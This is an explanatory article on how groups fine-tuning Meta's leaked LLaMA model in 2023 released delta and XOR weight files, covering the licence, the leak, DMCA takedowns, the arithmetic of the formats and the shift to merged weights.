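# Delta and XOR releases of LLaMA fine-tunes in 2023

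## Meta's restricted release of LLaMA and the leak of its weights, February and March 2023

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, released to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. In the following months, several groups trained modified versions of it, and each published a file that recorded the difference between its version and Meta's original. Some groups computed the difference by subtraction and called the file a delta, while others compared the two versions bit by bit and published an XOR file. To get a working model, users had to find their own copy of LLaMA and combine it with the file. The groups chose this form because Meta's licence limited who could have LLaMA and what they could do with it. By then, however, somebody had leaked LLaMA, and anyone could download it.

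### Weights, base models and fine-tunes

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how a neural network processes its inputs. During training, the computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

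Few organisations can afford this first round of training. For the largest LLaMA model, Meta ran 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 21 days, or roughly a million chip-hours. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, compared LLaMA to the autocomplete in an email program. A user who wanted to learn about relativity got better results by typing the beginning of a sentence, such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is", than by asking a question.

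Fine-tuning makes a base model more useful by training its finished weights further on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. When a developer adjusts all the weights, the fine-tuned model has the same number of weights as the base model, in the same arrangement, with each value changed slightly or not at all. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, but it requires either the base model's weights or a service that trains them on the developer's behalf.

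Holding a model's weights also gives a user control that access through a company's server does not. OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT only through a web page and a programming interface, so every request passed through its machines. As the news site The Decoder noted, this let OpenAI control the applications and filter out violent or sexual content. OpenAI could also close an account or withdraw a model. Someone who has the weights and the code can run the model on their own hardware without an account or the maker's filters. They can also fine-tune it for purposes the maker would have refused, and the maker has no technical means of taking the copy back.

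### What Meta released, and to whom

LLaMA came in four sizes, which Meta labelled 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B after the approximate number of weights in billions. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the counts more precisely as 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion. At two bytes per weight, the four models together take up about 235 gigabytes.

The smaller models attracted the most interest. Touvron and colleagues had trained them on far more text than was usual for their size, one trillion tokens for each of the two smallest, because a small model trained for longer takes less computing power to run than a large one of equal quality. Their 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of its 175 billion parameters. It ran on a single GPU, so people outside the large companies could hope to use it and perhaps fine-tune it.

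In its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that restricted access to large models had held back research into their bias, toxicity and false statements. It said it would still limit access to LLaMA "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", releasing the model under a non-commercial research licence and deciding on applications case by case. Academic researchers could apply, as could people affiliated with government, civil society and industry research laboratories.

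The code for running the model was public. A copy of Meta's *LLaMA* code repository preserves the procedure for getting the weights. Applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed them a signed link, which is a web address with an authorising code built in, and they pasted it into a download script. Meta checked the applicant only once, before sending the email. After that, the server checked only the link, so anyone who had it could download the weights.

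### The licence

A copy of Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* survives on a website of the software company Wind River. Wolfe reports in *Beyond LLaMA* that applicants had to agree not to use LLaMA commercially and to keep any derivative models under the same licence. The Wind River copy contains both conditions, so it is probably the text that applicants accepted, though other wording may differ.

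The agreement takes effect when a person clicks "I Accept" or uses the software. It defines "Software" as any computer program, algorithm, source code, object code or software that Meta makes available under the licence. The definition does not mention weights or parameters.

Under Section 1(a), the licensee may "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works of the Software", solely for the licensee's own non-commercial research. (A derivative work, in copyright law, is a new work based on an existing protected one.) The licence is personal, and the licensee may not assign or sublicense it without Meta's written consent. An attempt to do so without consent is void and ends the licence immediately. A researcher could therefore have the right to distribute something for research but no power to give the recipient any rights in it. Under Section 1(c), Meta reserves all rights it has not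 expressly granted.

Section 2 lists what the licensee must not do or "permit, assist or cause any third party to" do. It first bans commercial and production use, then military and nuclear purposes, surveillance and biometric processing. These bans extend to derivative works and to data that the software produces. The section also forbids licensees to get round any security measure or usage restriction, or to impose terms on LLaMA that conflict with the licence.

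Under section 3, anyone who distributes copies or derivative works must include the licence itself and a notice of Meta's copyright. Section 7 ends the licence automatically on any breach, and lets Meta end it at any time by giving notice. Under section 11, Meta waives no right by failing to enforce it, which would matter to anyone hoping that Meta's silence amounted to consent. Once files of differences existed, people disputed how these terms applied to them.

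### The leak

About a week after Meta began taking applications, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download large files in pieces from one another's computers, so a rights holder has no central host to shut down. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* identifies the user as "llamanon" and puts the post on a Thursday evening, Indian time, in a thread where people tried out chatbots. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* says Friday, and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* gives 3 March, which was a Friday.

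Someone then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files, to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub. It placed the torrent link beside the Google form, and its title recommended the torrent as a way to save bandwidth. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* described this as mockery of the application process.

Presser started by downloading the torrent. In an interview with The Verge, whose transcript he published under his GitHub name, shawwn, he recalled that the download was going to take more than 16 hours. He didn't want to wait, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found Meta's download script, which still contained the signed link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link worked, so he downloaded the weights from Meta's server within about half an hour and told everyone.

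He also wrote a script that let others do the same and posted it on GitHub as *llama-dl*. It fetched all four sizes in under 20 minutes, about 18 times as fast as the torrent by his measurement. To show that the files were genuine, he pointed a torrent program at the folder he had downloaded. The program immediately began sharing the files with other users, which meant the files matched the torrent's contents.

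Meta closed the link within two hours of Presser's announcement, at 2:43 a.m. US Central time according to his running notes. By 3:58 he had copied everything to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and changed the script to download from there. Most hosts charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which can cost the distributor of a popular model this size thousands of dollars, but R2 charged nothing for outgoing data. Presser assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA through his copy, though he gave no count.

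In the notes to *llama-dl*, Presser conceded that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but he doubted that Meta would pursue people for trying out what it had promoted as open. He thought it important that individual hackers could experiment with the same tools as professionals. He accepted that models might one day be too dangerous to share, but thought LLaMA was far from that point. The torrent was already public, so his script mainly made the weights faster and easier to download. Presser believed that an approved applicant, rather than a Meta employee, had leaked the weights, and that Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. He inferred both from how the application process appeared to work.

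Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. Two US senators wrote to the company about the leak in June 2023.

Users got LLaMA running on modest equipment. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13B model on a MacBook. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, connected a model of the same size to Discord as a bot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted into producing hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the bot illustrates the limits of gated access as much as the risks of the leak, because approved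 copies, like leaked ones, run without Meta's filters.

### The takedown notice and the unanswered copyright question

Meta relied mainly on takedown notices, which are demands under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that a website remove material said to infringe copyright. It began sending them in early March. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, publicised one such request and cautioned users against uploading LLaMA's weights. Some had already done so. The history of baffo32's Hugging Face repository *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* shows that the 7B model was imported, with a licence file, on 5 March.

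Meta's agent, OpSec Online, sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. The notice listed only one location, Presser's llama-dl, but alleged that "all or most of the forks", the copies other users had made under their own accounts, infringed to the same extent. Because of this allegation, and because the network contained more than one hundred copies, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

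GitHub's removal of 403 repositories had less effect than the number suggests, because the repositories helped people download the weights but did not contain them. The archived version of llama-dl consists of a page of notes and the download script, while the weights were on Cloudflare's servers and in the torrent. Meta's complaint did cover this, since it objected to "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property. However, people who already had LLaMA kept it, and the torrent went on circulating.

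Users can contest a DMCA takedown by sending a counter-notice. GitHub restores the disputed material 10 to 14 days after receiving one, unless the copyright owner begins legal action first, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Presser drafted a counter-notice dated 31 March, apparently with a chatbot's help. In it, Presser argued that LLaMA was not copyrightable because Meta had trained it on public data, because it expressed facts and ideas that copyright does not protect, and because weights are functional rather than creative.

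The first of these arguments was weak. The draft described most of the training data as public domain, whereas Touvron and colleagues described theirs only as publicly available. Two-thirds of it came from a general web crawl, and web pages ordinarily remain under their authors' copyright. The broader claim has held up better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights. It considers coverage unlikely, but for a different reason, which is that copyright requires a human author.

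Presser's draft counter-notice never led to a test of Meta's copyright claim. It still had blanks for his name and address, and it is unclear whether he sent it. A valid counter-notice would have forced Meta either to go to court or to let GitHub restore the repository. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* later featured a Business Insider report whose headline described Meta as using copyright to protect its model while arguing against the law for everyone else.

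### A research group's position in mid-March

By the middle of March, researchers at Stanford University had announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that the team was holding back the weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

A complete set of Alpaca weights would have been LLaMA's weights with slightly different values. Posting them openly would have given a working derivative of Meta's model to people Meta had never approved, under a licence that the Stanford team could not pass on, while Meta was already sending takedown requests. But withholding them did little to keep LLaMA itself from anyone. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for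 it.

Developers who wanted to stay on good terms with Meta kept the weights out of their own projects. The instructions for llama.cpp, a popular program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, said that the project would never provide them, and ggml-org's *Update README.md* added a bold warning to request access from Facebook. Leaving out the weights was simple for a project that contained only code. It was harder for a group that had fine-tuned LLaMA, because its work consisted of small changes to billions of Meta's weights, and it needed a way to publish those changes without the original weights.

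## How delta and XOR files worked, March and April 2023

### Alpaca and the request to Meta

In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford announced on 13 March that they had fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers, which they had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500. The training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

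The group published the examples and the training recipe and opened a web demo, but it did not release the weights. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had "reached out to Meta to obtain guidance" on releasing them, both for the 7B model and for fine-tuned versions of the larger ones. In the README of their code repository, Stanford Alpaca, they stated more definitely that they would release the weights if LLaMA's creators gave permission. Safety does not seem to have been the obstacle, since the recipe was so simple that the group expected the weights to add very little risk to what it had already published.

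In April the group published a weight diff for the 7B model. A change to the Stanford Alpaca README put the diff under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence and deleted a sentence about larger versions that the group had been evaluating. Neither Stanford nor Meta appears to have published a reply to the request. The choice of a diff suggests that Stanford never got permission to post complete weights, though Meta may have privately approved a diff or not answered.

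### The releases that followed

LMSYS, a group of students and professors from the University of California, Berkeley, and four other universities, announced the chatbot Vicuna on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group spent around $300 fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The Decoder reported that LMSYS released the code before the weights. An early README for *FastChat*, LMSYS's repository for Vicuna's code, survives in a mirror. In it, the group wrote that it planned to publish delta weights but was "still figuring out a proper way to do so".

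FastChat's later documentation dates the first deltas to 30 March too, but the records of Hugging Face, which hosted the files, suggest 3 April. The history of LMSYS's *vicuna-13b-delta-v0* (2023) begins on that day. Another user, jeffwan (2023), posted a merged copy the same day in *vicuna-13b*, labelled as LLaMA plus the delta, so the delta must have been available by then. The history of LMSYS's *vicuna-7b-delta-v0* (2023) shows that a 7B version was online by 6 April, when the group corrected the settings of its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). In the FastChat documentation, LMSYS says it used the delta format "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

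Another Berkeley group released the dialogue model Koala in the same week. The developer young-geng (2023) uploaded its weight diffs to *koala* on 6 April. According to *Koala 7b*, a copy of the project's documentation, the group used this format because LLaMA's licence meant it could not "directly release" the fine-tuned weights. On its own page, *Koala*, the group prohibited any use other than academic research.

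OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, was the first of these publishers to use XOR. The files for its *oasst-sft-6-llama-30b-xor* (2023) date from 22 April, according to the release's history. They applied to the LLaMA model that Meta labelled 33B and developers usually called 30B. OpenAssistant also cited the licence, which it said made it impossible to "directly distribute" models made from LLaMA. On 29 April, PygmalionAI released *pygmalion-7b* (2023), a conversational model, as XOR files with a similar script.

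StableVicuna appeared between those two releases. CarperAI, a research team supported by Stability AI, made it by training Vicuna further with human feedback. The history of CarperAI's *stable-vicuna-13b-delta* (2023) begins on 26 April, and The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* reproduces Stability AI's announcement of 28 April. CarperAI computed the delta against LLaMA rather than Vicuna, so users did not have to reconstruct Vicuna first. Stability AI gave no reason for the format, but it told users to apply to Meta for the base weights. In its *StableVicuna-13B* documentation, CarperAI put the delta under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence and noted that Meta's licence covered the base.

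The Koala and OpenAssistant notices both rely on the word "directly". Their publishers accepted that they could not distribute a working model made from LLaMA, but assumed that they could distribute a file that someone who already had the LLaMA weights could use to make one. Neither notice cites a licence clause that draws this distinction.

### Subtraction and rounding

For each weight w in the base model and its fine-tuned value w′, the publisher of a delta calculates

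d = w′ − w

and the user recovers the fine-tuned weight by addition:

w′ = w + d

If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.75 to 0.8125, the publisher stores the difference, 0.0625, and a user who has LLaMA adds it to 0.75. Someone without LLaMA can't tell from 0.0625 whether the fine-tuned weight is 0.8125, 0.1 or −0.3.

In theory this always works, but computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 for these models. One common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the power of two, and ten for the position between that power of two and the next. The values it can represent are therefore close together near zero and further apart away from it. Between 0.5 and 1 they are about 0.0005 apart, and the computer rounds anything in between.

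Rounding can erase a small fine-tuned weight. If the original weight w is 1 and the fine-tuned weight w′ is 0.0001, the true difference is −0.9999. The nearest available values are −1 and roughly −0.9995, so the computer stores −1. When the user adds this to 1, the result is 0 instead of 0.0001.

This cannot happen when the two weights have the same sign and neither is more than twice the other, because the subtraction is then exact, a standard result in computer arithmetic called Sterbenz's lemma. Both weights are whole multiples of the spacing between representable numbers around the smaller one, and their difference is no larger than the smaller one, so the difference also fits in the available bits. The pair 0.75 and 0.8125 meets the condition. Most other pairs probably do too, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The most likely exceptions are weights near zero, because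 even a slight change can more than double them or change their sign. Even then, the error is at most about a thousandth of the change, which matters little unless the change was far larger than the resulting weight.

Taori and colleagues avoided most of this error with a script that converts both models to 32-bit numbers before it subtracts and again before it adds. Between 0.5 and 1, these numbers are only about 0.00000006 apart, so the troublesome pair of 1 and 0.0001 comes back almost unchanged. The extra precision doubles the size of a 7B model's diff, from 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 27 at 32 bits.

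The two models also had to have the same shape. Alpaca's vocabulary included a padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length, but LLaMA's did not. This left Alpaca with a few weights that had no counterpart in LLaMA, so the script adds a matching entry to LLaMA before doing any arithmetic.

### Running the conversion

Alpaca's recovery script ends with two checks. It first adds up all the recovered weights and compares the total with 50637.1836, the sum for the correct model. If the totals differ by more than 0.01, the script stops and warns that some files may be corrupt. This check could catch a damaged download or the wrong base model, but according to a comment in the code, it is not rigorous. For example, swapping two weights would leave the sum unchanged, as would errors that cancel out. The script then prompts the recovered model to list three technologies that make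 life easier and prints the answer so that the user can see whether it makes sense.

FastChat's instructions called for about 30 gigabytes of memory to convert Vicuna 7B and 60 to convert Vicuna 13B, more than an ordinary laptop had. An adapted copy of the conversion script, *apply_delta.py*, shows why. It loads the entire delta and the entire base model at two bytes per weight, about 26 gigabytes each for the 13B model, and then adds them weight by weight. For smaller machines, an option split both sets of files into pieces and kept most of them on disk. According to FastChat, this could keep memory use below 16 gigabytes.

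Before applying a delta or XOR file, users had to convert Meta's files to the format of Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models. Koala instead required the format of EasyLM, its developers' own software. FastChat's developers traced some tokenizer problems to the way users had converted LLaMA, and advised them to repeat the conversion with a newer version of Transformers. CarperAI told users of StableVicuna to install a specific version of Transformers, following a suggestion from the Vicuna team.

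### XOR files

XOR, short for "exclusive or", compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying it twice with the same value restores the original bits. If the publisher XORs the fine-tuned weights with the base weights, the user can XOR the result with the base weights to recover the fine-tuned weights exactly. No rounding occurs because XOR operates on the weights' bits rather than their numeric values.

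In the 16-bit format, 0.75 is 0011 1010 0000 0000, and 0.8125 is 0011 1010 1000 0000. Programmers shorten these to 0x3A00 and 0x3A80, with one character for every four bits. The two strings differ in a single bit, so the XOR is 0000 0000 1000 0000, or 0x0080. XORing 0x0080 with 0x3A00 gives 0x3A80 again. The method also recovers the weight that 16-bit subtraction lost:

| | Slight change | Extreme change |
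|---|---|---|
| Base weight | 0.75 (0x3A00) | 1 (0x3C00) |
| Fine-tuned weight | 0.8125 (0x3A80) | 0.0001 (0x068E) |
| Delta, stored in 16 bits | 0.0625 | −1 |
| Base plus delta | 0.8125 | 0 |
| XOR of base and fine-tuned weight | 0x0080 | 0x3A8E |
| Base XOR the stored value | 0.8125 | 0.0001 |

XOR gives this exact result only if the base is also exact. Suppose a user's copy has the next lower 16-bit value, about 0.7495, instead of 0.75. Adding the delta gives 0.8120, an error of only 0.0005, which would hardly affect the model. XORing with 0x0080 gives about 0.687, an error of 0.125.

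OpenAssistant's XOR script made the requirement even stricter because it worked on whole files. The delta scripts opened both models, looked up each weight by name and added the matching pair, so the arrangement of the weights on disk did not matter. The XOR script combined the user's file with the published file byte by byte, from the beginning. If a different version of the conversion software had put the weights in another order or written a slightly longer header, every later byte would have been combined with the wrong byte and the output would have been useless.

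OpenAssistant therefore gave detailed instructions for the conversion. Users had to create a clean environment with Python 3.10, install a specific revision of Transformers and fixed versions of four other packages, and compare their list of installed software with the team's. The team had tested the process only on Linux, and some users reported that it failed on Windows.

Users also had to compare checksums at three points. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. The instructions listed five for Meta's original files, fourteen for the converted files and fourteen for the finished model. Unlike with Alpaca's sum, users could tell from these which file had gone wrong and at what stage. The tokenizer's vocabulary file has the same checksum before and after decoding, so fine-tuning had not altered it and its XOR file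 contained only zeros. The script also gave one harmless error message, about a small file of added tokens that had no counterpart in LLaMA.

OpenAssistant changed its repository eight more times in the five days after it uploaded the files. Nearly all of these changes were labelled as README edits, so the first instructions had probably not been enough. On 8 May, PygmalionAI changed its script to stop XORing the configuration files, which are short text files that contain no weights, because even a difference in spacing could have corrupted them.

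### Why XOR files were not secure encryption

An XOR file resembles the output of a one-time pad, a cipher in which the sender XORs a message with a key of the same length and the recipient XORs the result with the same key to recover the message. The cipher is unbreakable if the key is random, secret and never reused. In an XOR release, LLaMA's weights served as the key, but they met none of these conditions.

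The LLaMA weights were no longer secret after the leak, and the publishers themselves supplied the scripts and instructions for decoding. The key was also closely related to the message. Fine-tuned weights resemble the base weights so closely that their leading bits usually agree, and the XOR file has zeros in those places. A reader without LLaMA can tell from 0x0080 that fine-tuning left the weight's sign and approximate size unchanged, but can't tell what they were. Different groups also used the same base. If two of them published XOR files against identical copies, anyone could XOR the files together to cancel out the base and get the exact difference between the two fine-tunes.

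None of this would have let someone without LLaMA run the model. CarperAI warned that StableVicuna did not work from the delta alone, and the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry lists the model as not functional out of the box for this reason. But ordinary software will load a delta, because it has the same layout as a complete model. Hugging Face's page for LMSYS's *vicuna-13b-delta-v0* even includes the site's standard code for generating text, as it would for a complete model. That code would run, but it would use the differences as weights and produce nonsense.

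### Difference files and adapters

Neither format saved space. The delta for Vicuna 13B takes up 26 gigabytes, as much as the complete model at two bytes per weight. The two weight files of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-7b* total 13.5 gigabytes, also the size of the full model. A difference file has an entry for every weight, and a zero takes up as much room as any other number unless somebody compresses the file.

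Developers who wanted a small file could train an adapter instead. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base weights alone and learns a compact correction to some of them. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

In LLaMA 13B, many of the matrices have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 81,920 numbers, about 0.3 per cent as many. The product BA is also a delta, but it is limited to changes that two narrow matrices can produce. Subtracting the base from a fully fine-tuned model gives changes without that limit, so a publisher can't generally reduce them to an adapter without losing information.

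Adapters were much smaller than full models. An adapter that ntdas published in *pygmalion_6B_yaya*, for a different model with about six billion weights, takes up 14.7 megabytes, while the whole model would need about 12 gigabytes. Training also needed less memory. The Stanford Alpaca README estimated that full fine-tuning of a 7B model needs about 112 gigabytes of GPU memory, and that LoRA could cut this to about 28.

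Adapters and difference files both require the base model, but at different times. A Vicuna user needed LLaMA only once, for the conversion, and could then delete it and keep the merged weights. Someone with an adapter normally keeps the base and loads the two together, so one copy of the base can be used with many adapters. They can also add BA to W once and save the result.

Small add-ons could also depend on difference files. In April, Willison (2023) described MiniGPT-4, which combined Vicuna 13B with an image model so that users could chat about pictures. MiniGPT-4's own weights were 45 megabytes and were not a LoRA adapter. They were useless without Vicuna, which LMSYS supplied only as a 26-gigabyte delta.

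## How users obtained the base weights and why the format was dropped, April to August 2023

### The publishers' instructions for getting LLaMA

Anyone who downloaded a delta or XOR file also needed a copy of LLaMA, and the publishers gave different advice about finding one. The Stanford group assumed that users had got their copy from Meta. In a copy of its Alpaca instructions on the code-hosting site Hack Liberty, the first step is to convert "Meta's released weights" to the Transformers format. *Koala 7b* has a similar first step, with a script for converting "the official torch checkpoint from Meta".

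Approved researchers had already accepted Meta's licence and downloaded the weights, so they needed no further guidance. The difference file gave them only the results of the fine-tuning. People without approval could follow the same steps with files from the torrent, because the scripts could not detect how a user had obtained LLaMA. They could also use the checksums in OpenAssistant's instructions to confirm that a stranger's copy was genuine.

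Some publishers openly catered for people who lacked approval for the weights. In a note in its instructions, OpenAssistant told readers who did not have the original weights "and cannot obtain one" that some users had succeeded with another model as the base. On a sister release's Hugging Face page, the note links to a copy of LLaMA 30B posted by a user called elinas. That copy was already in the Transformers format, so users could skip the conversion, although OpenAssistant would not help them if something went wrong.

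MiniGPT-4, an image chatbot built on Vicuna, had a guide called *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*. The guide said that "LLAMA's rules" prevented the developers from distributing LLaMA, and told users to get it by following Hugging Face's instructions, which was the official route, "or from the Internet".

There is no known count of how many people used the files with approved copies of LLaMA and how many used leaked ones. Some approved researchers had reasons to prefer an unofficial copy, so using one does not show that a person lacked approval. On the *llama-7b* page, a user called huggyllama offered LLaMA 7B in the Transformers format and asked people to use it only if Meta had approved them and they had either lost their copy or had trouble converting it. Nothing on the page suggests that anyone checked whether users met these conditions.

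### Unofficial copies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted several such copies of the base weights alongside the difference files, so users could get both from the same site. One of the earliest came from the decapoda-research account. The history preserved in baffo32's repository shows that the uploader replaced an "unreliable conversion" of the 7B model on 8 March 2023 and adjusted the settings the next day.

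Other users duplicated this copy. One posted the files on Hugging Face with decapoda-research's description and offered to delete them if they broke a policy the uploader didn't know about. Another user converted LLaMA 30B for a later OpenAssistant XOR release and posted the result on Hugging Face with a list of checksums, which spared others the exacting conversion. The checksums match those OpenAssistant had given for its April release, so the same files would have worked for both releases. The page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use, although Meta had never offered LLaMA on those terms.

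The unofficial copies long outlasted the difference files. A version of the huggyllama page on Hugging Face from well after 2023 lists 181,925 downloads in a month and 87 adapters linked to the copy. One program may download the same model many times, so the download figure is not a count of people, but it shows that developers still relied on the copy.

### Koala and the merged re-uploads

A user who had both halves could also publish the finished model, as happened with Koala. Its developers announced it on 3 April, judging by the date in the URL of the blog post that young-geng linked. The weight diffs appeared on Hugging Face on 6 April, and the next day a user called TheBloke, who repackaged other people's models, posted the complete 7B model.

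The date of this upload comes from the history of TheBloke's *koala-7B-HF* (2023), whose file list shows two weight files totalling about 13.5 gigabytes, the size of a full 7B model. TheBloke posted the 13B version the same day, according to *koala 13B HF* (2023), a listing by the hosting company Featherless.

TheBloke's page for the 13B model offered the finished model and listed the commands that had produced it. The commands download EasyLM, Koala's diff and a copy of LLaMA 13B from TheBloke's Hugging Face account. They then convert LLaMA to EasyLM's format, combine it with the diff and convert the result to the Transformers format. For the smaller model, TheBloke used a copy of LLaMA 7B that the user nyanko7 had posted.

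Most people had no reason to repeat the conversion. Koala's instructions for the 7B model required users to download the diff (13.5 gigabytes, according to young-geng's *koala_7b_diff_v2*) and another 13.5 gigabytes of LLaMA, then run the conversion. With TheBloke's version, they downloaded 13.5 gigabytes and could run the model immediately, without needing a copy of LLaMA. The diff kept Koala from people without LLaMA only as long as everyone who could combine the two kept the result private. After one person published it, the diff was mainly useful to people who wanted to do the conversion themselves or preferred to stay within the licence.

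The merged upload also indirectly gave away LLaMA. Since Koala's developers had computed d = w′ − w, anyone with the merged weights w′ and the public diff d could calculate

w = w′ − d

and recover Meta's base weights, apart from small rounding errors. There was little practical need for this while complete copies of LLaMA were so easy to find. But it means that a difference file and a merged model, posted by two different people, together amounted to a release of the base.

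TheBloke then made versions that ordinary computers could run more easily. TheBloke's *koala-7B-GGML* (2023), a repository for the program llama.cpp, dates from 9 April. For the 13B model, TheBloke offered versions compressed (quantized) from sixteen bits per weight to four, five or eight. At four bits, 13 billion weights take up roughly 7 gigabytes instead of 26. Quantizing the delta would not have given users this saving, because the conversion still required LLaMA at full precision. They had to merge the files first and quantize the result, or download an already quantized version.

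TheBloke kept Koala's terms on the page, including the restriction to academic research, and also asked for donations through Patreon and Ko-fi. Users willing to ignore the restriction no longer had to get through Meta's application process first.

The merged Koala model also outlasted one of the original downloads. By March 2026, the European Open Source AI Index had found the Google Drive folder for Koala's diff empty. Hugging Face hosted the diffs too, and TheBloke's merged 13B model was still available there in July 2026, with 182 downloads in the previous month.

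### Takedown requests on Hugging Face

Meta is known to have complained to Hugging Face about copies of LLaMA, but not about merged models or difference files. Hugging Face's public index, *takedown notices*, lists 15 notices from June 2022 to July 2024. One came from Meta, on 6 March 2023, and its file name refers to LLaMA. The first Vicuna delta appeared on the site four weeks later, so the notice can't have concerned a difference file. The index has no further notice from anyone until 22 August, by which time Vicuna had moved to Llama 2.

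Meta's notice to GitHub, sent on 20 March, also predates the deltas and named only llama-dl and its copies. The public record therefore contains no example of Meta acting against a delta file, an XOR file or a merged model, though Meta may have complained privately and Hugging Face may not have listed every request.

Hugging Face staff announced in *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion attached to one copy of LLaMA, that Meta had requested a takedown and that they were investigating. They invited Meta and the uploader to respond publicly "for accountability and transparency". The uploader, nyanko7, replied that the repository was "merely a dataset dump" and was not meant to infringe anyone's rights. In the same reply, nyanko7 recommended two other copies of LLaMA on the site, including one from decapoda-research.

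Vice quoted this notice in March and reported that the flagged repository was offline, though it described the repository as being on GitHub. Other copies stayed up. TheBloke used nyanko7's copy of the 7B model for Koala in April. The history of linhvu's *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf* shows that decapoda-research's 7B model was still available on 30 May, when linhvu duplicated it. By then, nearly three months had passed since Meta's notice, and the uploader's reply had pointed Hugging Face's staff to the decapoda-research account.

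### The senators' letter of 6 June

In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta to account for the leak and its response. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023) noted that they had held a hearing on AI in May, with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the witnesses.

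In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably" within days, and that given the "seemingly minimal protections", Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". Their complaint was less about the person who leaked the weights than about Meta's decision to distribute downloadable copies without, as far as they could see, meaningfully assessing the consequences.

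The senators accepted that outside researchers could find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. They objected, however, that a company cannot update released copies when people abuse them, as it can a model on its own servers. As an example of misuse, they wrote that LLaMA produced a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, while ChatGPT refused. The comparison is uneven, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and LLaMA was only a base model. But it supports their narrower point that Meta had put few restrictions into the model itself, and so had relied on controlling who received it.

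Hawley and Blumenthal asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to keep the model from spreading. They also asked what Meta had done since the release, including any DMCA notices and cease-and-desist letters, and requested the documents. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API (a programming interface to a model on the company's servers) or a restricted environment of its own. They requested answers by 15 June.

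The number of approved researchers would have helped show how many people could use the difference files as their publishers intended. The senators did not ask about the files, and they mentioned Alpaca only to say that its developers had taken the chatbot down over incorrect and troubling answers. Stanford's weight diff had been public since April, and anyone with LLaMA could use it to run Alpaca at home.

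### From merged Vicuna to Llama 2

LMSYS stopped using deltas for new versions of Vicuna just over two weeks after the letter. It had released version 1.1 on 12 April as another set of deltas, but on 22 June it released the 7B, 13B and 33B models of version 1.3 with complete weights. They were still based on the original LLaMA. The FastChat documentation lists the change as "Provide merged weights directly instead of delta weights" and gives no reason.

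LMSYS may have dropped the deltas because they had become a lot of work for little benefit. People could already download merged copies of Vicuna, such as jeffwan's, and Meta had taken no known action against them. LMSYS may instead have had Meta's permission, but this is less likely because it did not announce any. Llama 2 can't explain the decision, because Meta did not release it until almost four weeks later.

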